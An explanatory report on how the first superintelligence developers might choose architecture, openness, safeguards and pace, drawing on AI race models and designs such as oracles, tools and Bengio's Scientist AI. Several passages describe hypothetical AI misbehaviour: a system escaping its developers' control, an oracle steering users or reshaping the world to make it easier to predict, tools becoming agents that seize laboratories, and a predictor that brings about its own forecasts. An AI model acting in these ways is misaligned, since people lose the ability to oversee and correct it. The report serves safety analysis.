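# Design choices for the first superintelligence projects: architecture, openness and safety measures

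## What the first developers have to decide

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are working towards one. The first to succeed will have had to decide what kind of system to build, how much of the work to publish, what safeguards to require, when to let others use the system, how to deal with rivals, and how fast to go. Each choice affects both how likely the system is to cause an accident or escape its developers' control and how hard other developers race. These effects often conflict, and much of the disagreement in this area is about which matters more.

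Being strong in some domains isn't enough to meet this definition. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Noam Brown, a researcher there, claimed that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Brown in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), found the model poor at working out what its users wanted. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence even more strictly, as a system more capable than large organizations of people.

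### How developers make a model

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, described the recipe in a post of late 2026 as building a very large computer, using it to train a model to predict text, and then applying other methods to draw out what the model can do. In the prediction stage, called pretraining, the model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many current models also write out their working before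 they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, makes them much more capable.

Developers track pretraining with log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a test text of N tokens it is

−(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

which is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, Pachocki reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing new results on open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, these models gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% respectively, taking the geometric mean. Small steps on the scale have gone together with large changes in ability, and for that reason Pachocki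 wants developers to share the measure and to agree on a level they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. He concedes some awkward gaps. The measure misses everything that chain of thought adds, companies test on different data, and nobody knows how low the figure can go.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Partial versions already exist, with models writing research code and producing training data for their successors. Pachocki calls the process "full" only if it runs with no human oversight. Genewein and colleagues explain why the loop could matter so much. If progress feeds on itself at a constant rate, growth is exponential. If each gain also raises the rate, growth is hyperbolic and would mathematically reach infinity in a finite time. In practice, some shortage or other limit slows growth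 long before that, but nobody yet knows at what point this would happen in automated AI research.

Accounts differ on how far the loop has already gone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, which he attributed primarily to AI's growing ability to build the next generation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Pachocki attributes the steep acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress in 2026 mostly to long-running research and spending on computers, and only in smaller part to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He also thinks AI could produce a burst of advances in pretraining research as soon as 2027. The two accounts differ in scope, since Pachocki discusses only pretraining at one company, and both draw on records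 that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Why being first might matter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means that is large enough to let a project dominate the world completely. According to Bostrom, whether the leading project gets one depends on how its lead over the second project compares with the length of the takeoff, the period when a system goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead finishes it before the next project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time.

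Rough arithmetic suggests that automated research could greatly widen a short lead. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. This combines growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from better algorithms, rounded down. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead has about 1.8 times as much effective compute as its rival. Suppose the leader then automates enough research that its algorithms improve ten times as fast. If its rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader will by then have about 22 times as much effective compute. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that nothing leaks to the rival, and 22 times the effective compute need not make a system anything like 22 times as capable.

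Some analysts worry that a state with such a lead could cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its missile submarines or by building an impenetrable missile defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes these fears and the doubts about them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. Rendall and colleagues add the more basic objection that a state or company has a decisive advantage only if it controls its superintelligence, and that a system that escaped control might hold the dominant position itself.

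The main doubt, though, is that the leading developers may stay close together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, at least between countries. Leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Followers also copy published techniques and buy older training data at a discount. Both of the institute's figures are estimates from scarce evidence, and they describe a situation in which the leaders sell access to their best models. A company that kept its strongest system in-house and used it for AI research would give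 its followers much less to copy. The closeness of the field so far is therefore weaker evidence about the final stage of development than it seems.

Rendall and colleagues point out that the mere possibility of a takeover by whoever builds superintelligence first could set off an arms race. The belief that such a takeover is possible can therefore do damage even if it is false.

### Who is in the running

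As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading developers, and all three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Their order depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, but only at its most expensive setting; one setting down, Mowshowitz notes, "everyone is tied at 62". In blind votes by users between 16 and 22 November, Google's models took the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Amodei says, in a passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Chinese developers include large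 firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Outside estimates of their lag fit Amodei's range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026) puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind. ChinaTalk reports an average of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI, and adds two more because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) expects that tighter chip rules and defences against distillation could stretch the gap to nine months; it lists the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Gaps in points call for some caution, because the distance between the best model and the best one with open weights (weights that anyone may download) went from 3 points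 to 12 when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October.

### The choices, in the order a project meets them

A project first has to decide whether to build an oracle, which only answers questions, or an agent, which plans and acts towards goals over many steps with little human direction. An oracle leaves every action to a person, which gives people a chance to catch mistakes. But a project that builds an oracle gives up much of the work that customers pay for, and a rival may build an agent to do that work. The project also has to decide whether the system should reason in text that people can read.

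Developers also have to decide what to publish and disclose. They can share safety methods, test results, training methods and even model weights, or keep the project's very existence secret. A single disclosure can have mixed effects. In his post, Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures to help the industry set common safety standards, but he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting "a real cost to itself".

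Developers must also decide how to protect the weights against theft, what tests to run during training, and what conditions a model must meet before their own staff may use it. Conditions on internal use are easy to overlook, but a model can help build its successor months before any customer sees it, so checks that apply only at release come too late for that risk. All safeguards carry a safety tax, meaning the time, money or capability that a developer gives up for them.

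Developers can also release a model to only some customers. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public but restricts Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to vetted organizations and some enterprise customers. Wide release brings in revenue and exposes faults that a company's own testers missed, but it also gives trailing developers outputs they can use to train their own models.

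A project must also decide how to treat its rivals. It can compete with them, share safety work, agree on common rules or join forces. Companies that trust each other's precautions have less reason to cut their own, but they need some way to check those precautions. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

Developers have to decide how fast to proceed with each new model. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues what its developers intend). How long a company thinks it can delay depends on its lead, and few people can say what lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Qian asked this of people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing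 down, and none had a clear answer.

### When a safer project makes a worse race

A developer that is more careful than its rivals may want to get ahead of them, because a lead gives it room to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic used its lead this way in 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June. Amodei later said that the wait had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*, 2026). A company with no lead would have fallen behind by doing the same. But to gain a lead, a company has to advance the frontier, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry and less time for their own precautions. Formal models of AI races express this trade-off in equations.

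In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leader's good habits spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safer habits and one towards superintelligence, and is drawing others into both. Amodei grants that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading. Neither man offers measurements. The recruiting story comes from the company that benefits from it, and nobody has estimated how many months Anthropic's lead took from everyone else's safety work.

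## How competition lowers the safety a developer chooses

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious a developer can be without losing its lead to close rivals. The model has few parts, and most later models of AI races change one or two of them.

### The 2013 model

There are n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI. The probability that the AI is safe equals the winner's s, and if it isn't safe, it causes a disaster.

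In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The score makes the safety tax exact, because each unit of safety lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would. The relative size of this tax depends on μ, the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 4, a team that takes every precaution gives up a quarter of that gap. If μ is 0.5, even the strongest possible team loses when it takes every precaution and a rival takes none.

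Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only with a safety level below s − Δ. By going just under that level it wins, and its expected payoff is almost s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower expects (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes only if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader takes as much safety as it can without making an attack worthwhile, so it chooses

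s = min(1, Δ/e).

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to the follower than the 0.3 it would get by holding back. At the same enmity, the leader can choose total safety if its lead is 0.5, but neither team takes any precautions if there is no lead.

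The follower in this example never overtakes the leader, but the threat alone makes the leader build a dangerous system when it would rather build a safe one. Under the formula, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, without requiring anyone to speed up. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Nobody has measured e or μ for real developers, so the model can show whether a change would raise or lower the danger, but not how large the danger is.

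### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the analysis for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

With no information, every team chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e more to it than a rival's win. But lowering safety also adds ε to the risk when the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The full results follow, with every safety level capped at 1.

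| What teams know | Safety of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the top two | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

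Putting e = 0.5 into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster, again only as illustrations.

| Teams | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

A higher μ lowers the risk, because cutting safety then gives a team little advantage. More teams usually raise the risk. The exception is when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only teams that know they are weak take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

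Surprisingly, safety is highest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. With two teams and μ = 2, such teams choose total safety, because a cut would probably not change who wins. The gap between their capabilities is smaller than 0.5 in about 44% of cases, and if capabilities are public, the leader has to cut safety in all of those. Wide gaps can't offset these cuts, because teams that already take every precaution can't take more. When both μ and enmity are low, though, public information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the table's first row.

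Real developers test their models constantly, so they know a good deal about their own capabilities. The practical question is whether they should also know their rivals' capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the rivals are. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close have more reason to cut corners. In a summary for general readers, *information in risky technology races*, they add that openness keeps a developer from starting a dangerous race because it wrongly believes it is behind.

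In the 2013 model each team chooses once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If firms can hide progress until they deploy it, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so slowdowns are harder to sustain. The 2013 model's warning about information therefore fits a single, final decision better than the months or years before it, when firms can still react to each other.

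### Testing the assumptions

In the 2013 model, one project wins and the others drop out. Real projects might continue after another has succeeded, and then the winner's caution would not protect anyone from them. But if several projects could share the market, they would have less incentive to rush. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the rush comes from competing for a commercial prize and how much from each company bearing only part of the danger its own speed adds. His example follows three companies from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race, and would take 69 months under a rule that set the share of computing power they spend on research.

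Gan estimates how much risk would fall if the contest were removed, so that no company could win a bigger prize by arriving first. If development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, this change alone would close more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and following the rule. If full speed carries a 25% risk, the change would close 69% of the gap. The contest's share falls to 65% in the first case and 44% in the second when Gan averages over the order in which he removes the two causes. These estimates depend on his inputs, many of which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements.

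In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it instead reduces capability by t units, the same reasoning gives s = min(1, Δ/(te)), so halving t raises safety as much as doubling the lead. In the earlier example, either change would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The loss of capability could also be smaller than it looks if careful companies find it easier to hire, as Amodei's recruiting story implies. But the model leaves out the effect of speed on safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to study safety with each generation of models. Hurrying could therefore make a company's system more dangerous even if the company kept all its precautions.

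Both teams would also want a deal to take every precaution, but they can't make one because the follower would gain by breaking it. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader expects 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both took every precaution, they would expect 1 and 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the 2013 model with a promise to share extraordinary profits, gives a formula in which each team's average payoff rises in step with average safety. But if the teams agreed to take every precaution, the follower could drop its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

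Some bargains may hold without an outside enforcer. In *The IAEA Solution*, the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the stronger one shares other discoveries in return. Whether this works depends on the size of the prize and the gap between the two competitors. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can also give firms a reason to hold back now.

In the 2013 model, a regulator could considerably lower the chance of disaster by setting a minimum safety level. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.8, higher than the rule requires, because the follower would have to break the rule to beat it. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. This works only if the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule on every team.

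Gan's example is less encouraging about safety rules on their own. His companies can also speed up by moving computing power from customers to research, which a minimum level of safety work doesn't prevent. Making each company spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, while a shared rule on research lowers it to 4.1%. Gan expects that the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

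All these results depend on players calculating well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. Participants played in pairs, choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. A player who won or tied risked a setback, and that risk rose with the player's own unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

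A maximum risk of 90% rather than 60% made no detectable difference to how careful people were, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make them more careful. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent made one, other things being equal. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

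These patterns fit the idea that a lead makes caution easier. However, the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need a new test. The players also risked their own winnings, not a disaster for everyone. But *To regulate or not* (2019) used an earlier model with private risks and found that spreading the harm to others did not change the results.

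### When a worse disaster deters nobody

In the 2013 model, fear of a disaster restrains the follower, because it can win only by taking a bigger risk than the leader. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, removes that restraint. Two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work that people do. A safe AGI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are

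first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Going first is better than coming second whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster would be. But a player expects to gain from going first only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

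Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0. The two thresholds are then 12.5 and 62.5. If AGI is worth 50, the player who deploys expects to lose 10 and the one who waits expects to lose 40, so both want to go first. Doubling D raises the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region between them.

Tan also considers players who think they are more careful than their rivals. Going first is worth more to such a player, by D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. In the example, a player who puts its own chance of a safe AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains an extra 20, which is twice the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AGI were worth nothing. This is an extreme form of the argument for a careful leader, and it depends entirely on each developer's opinion of itself.

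Tan proposes two remedies. A developer could put down a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could share the prize. The deposit would have to be 2D to produce the best outcome for both players together, which Tan admits is more than any company or state could pay. In the example, the winner would have to give the second player about 44% of the value. Better monitoring would ease competitive pressure early in the race, but a player who saw its rival about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

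The weak point of Tan's model is that someone always deploys, so a player can choose only between going first and coming second. If both could wait, they could avoid the loss, and its size would matter again. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a research organization, in which cooperation can be stable when the loss from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan answers that they describe the decision before a race begins, whereas his players are already in one. That defends the model as a description of the last days of a race, but it doesn't show that developers must reach that stage.

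Still, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds, as Tan does, that rational developers may race at a loss. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Splitting the same total resources among more firms also raises the chance that AGI, once built, is catastrophic.

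### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May. In their model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and avoid that risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, so W corresponds to enmity. A catastrophe is worth −C. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set C to zero, so for the worst enemies a catastrophe is no worse than losing. In the newer model, C can be many times larger than the value of winning.

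A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by b = exp(0.15/σ), where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, b is about 4.5, enough to turn an even contest into an 82% chance. Let q be a state's chance of losing if both do the same. It will join a rival's pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − 1/b)q − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

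C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(b − 1)q − 1.

For two equally strong states that want only to win (W = 1), the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause, whatever each expects the other to do. Between the thresholds, racing together and pausing together are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust. Greater uncertainty, or a smaller advantage for the winner, lowers both thresholds.

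When one state is ahead, the two become willing to pause at different values of C. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. By these formulas, the leader will pause alone once C passes about 1.4, but the follower won't join it until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to about 38%. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more cautious but the follower less willing to pause, whereas in the 2013 model it always makes the outcome safer.

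Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do great harm, and point to opinion polls, open letters and international summits since 2023. This is weak evidence, because a summit declaration doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, and that ratio determines the outcome in their model. The 15% risk is a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. Two of them also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The states in the model choose only once, so neither can slow down, watch the other and then decide again.

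Tan and Roussel's team disagree because restraint achieves different things in their models. In Tan's race, a player who holds back leaves a rival to take the same gamble, whereas in Roussel's, a state that holds back may still win safely, and if its rival also pauses there is no catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh get both kinds of result from one game, in which firms can see and respond to each other's moves. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but a form of mutual restraint is. In a middle range, both are stable. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that firms facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too, and that when they can't observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first. For a developer in the middle range, slowing down makes most sense if its rivals can see it slow down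 and are likely to follow.

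## Oracle, tool or autonomous agent

Much of an AI system's safety depends on what kind of system the developer builds, although models of AI races treat safety as a single number that the developer can raise or lower. Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of system in *Superintelligence*.

| Kind | Takes in | Puts out | When people can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | An answer | Before anyone acts on the answer |
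| Genie | A command | Actions, until it has carried out the command | Before each command |
| Sovereign | A broad, lasting mandate | Actions, with no set end | When they write the mandate; later only if the design allows it |
| Tool | Data and a measure to score options by | Scores or a ranked list | Before anyone acts, and by changing the measure |

Suppose a government wants a vaccine against a new virus. It asks an oracle which protein would work best, and gets a design and perhaps a probability of success. Scientists then make the protein and run trials, and they can stop at any stage. But some answers are much harder to check than others. Anyone can check the solution to an equation by putting the numbers back in, but a rare side effect may appear only after millions of doses. Bostrom has two subtler worries, which the writer Gwern lists in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle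 might steer its users towards easy questions, or give answers that make the world simpler and therefore easier to predict.

A genie told to produce a vaccine that protects 90% of adults would book laboratories, order materials, run the experiments and then stop. Nobody approves the individual steps, so a gap in the command can lead to disaster. For example, the command doesn't rule out deliberately infecting people, which is the quickest way to measure protection. Bostrom suggests that a genie could first describe the likely results and wait for approval. This helps only if the description is honest and covers whatever people would object to.

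A sovereign with a mandate to protect people from infectious disease wouldn't need a command. It would detect a virus, make and distribute a vaccine, and go on to the next threat. That could save a lot of time in an epidemic, but a mistake in the mandate would do harm for as long as the system ran. For example, infections fall when people can't meet, so a mandate that counted only infections could lead to permanent confinement.

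The idea of a tool comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps. A tool works out which action scores best on some measure and displays the result, whereas an agent would carry the action out. A vaccine tool would rank a million molecules, and a chemist who disliked the top result could change the measure and run it again. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program. But a very capable search can turn up dangerous plans even if the program has no goals of its own. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most useful resources. The best plan for ending an epidemic might therefore be to put the AI in charge of the laboratories.

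Oracles and tools both rely on people to check their results, and people check less as they come to trust a system. Stuart Armstrong notes that a summary of a plan may leave out the drawback people would care about most.

Current models can fit more than one row of the table. The same model is an oracle when it answers a medical question and close to a genie when a company gives it a program to repair. Often the only difference is some code that passes the model's output to other software. A developer that wants the safety of an oracle therefore also has to stop its users, and anyone who steals the weights, from adding that code.

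### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that a large collection of separate AI services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services, could do everything a general agent could. Each service would perform a limited task with limited time and resources. For the vaccine, one service would predict protein shapes, another would propose candidates and a third would look for side effects, while people decided what to make. Other services would develop new services, so AI could still speed up AI research without any single system pursuing long-term goals.

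The proposal doesn't make agents impossible. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler says he doesn't mean to disregard concerns about them. According to that post, tools will likely be important parts of safe general systems, but the methods used to build such systems would probably also make dangerous agents easy to build.

A collection of services could also form a system that nobody designed. Genewein and colleagues count large groups of interacting AI systems as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Limits on each service may therefore do little to limit the whole, and someone would have to monitor what the services do together. Drexler also expected specialized services to win commercially, but so far customers have mostly bought a few general models and used them for many kinds of work. A general model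 can still do a short, limited job and then stop, much as Drexler proposed.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads research at the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, wants to build a very capable system that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and LawZero plans to increase the first while restricting the other two.

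The 2025 design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In principle it averages over all the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose there are two theories of how a virus enters cells. The first is 70% likely to be true, and if it is, a vaccine has a 60% chance of working. The second is 30% likely, and under it the vaccine has a 10% chance. The system would average the two chances, weighted by the probability of each theory, and answer 45%. Averaging also makes the system more cautious, because a theory that predicts a disaster raises the estimated risk even if the theory is probably wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the system: helping scientists, checking the actions of agents, and helping to build superintelligence more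 safely.

Scientist AI is easy to confuse with The AI Scientist, an agent that Lu and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in 2024. The AI Scientist carries out research and writes papers. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers could train such a system. They would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as a claim that somebody made. If someone wrote that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that they wrote it.

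During training, the system has to explain why an author made a claim, and one explanation it must consider is that the claim is true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even many people saying the Earth is flat wouldn't convince the model if a shared false belief explained the evidence better. Users can then ask whether something is true, whereas an ordinary language model mainly learns what a person would say about it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes plain-language statements that support an answer, so people can inspect some of the reasoning.

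Training must also never reward the system for the effects of its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose, plays for Brazil, and loses on purpose to be proved right. A predictor rewarded for forecasts that came true could similarly learn to bring about what it predicts. LawZero's system may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training compares its predictions only with a fixed set of data.

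To use the predictor as a check, a separate program asks it for two probabilities. One, p₁, is the chance that a harm named by the designers will occur if the system gives its answer. The other, p₀, is the chance of the same harm if it doesn't. The program withholds the answer if

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives them a 55% chance of working, but also finds a 30% chance that revealing this would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the left side would be about 3.7. Because the rule compares odds, an increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts as much as an increase from 1% to about 9%.

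The same rule could block an agent's actions, but only if there is a safe alternative. During an epidemic, for example, delaying a vaccine also causes deaths. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs separate analysis when doing nothing is risky.

### The proof and the prototypes

The 2026 paper includes a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In simplified notation, its main result is

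P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors before training so that those in each group fit the training objective nearly equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful effects, and R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that all support the same plan. For example, they imagine a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages. If 1% of predictors wrongly approved any given message, and the errors were independent, the share that approved all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

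This tiny number comes from the assumption of independence, which the proof doesn't make. A neural network uses the same weights for every answer, so one flaw could make it approve all 10,000 messages. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could disprove a low R by finding many dangerous predictors with a similar fit, but a failed search wouldn't prove that R is low. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or agents that developers build around the predictor.

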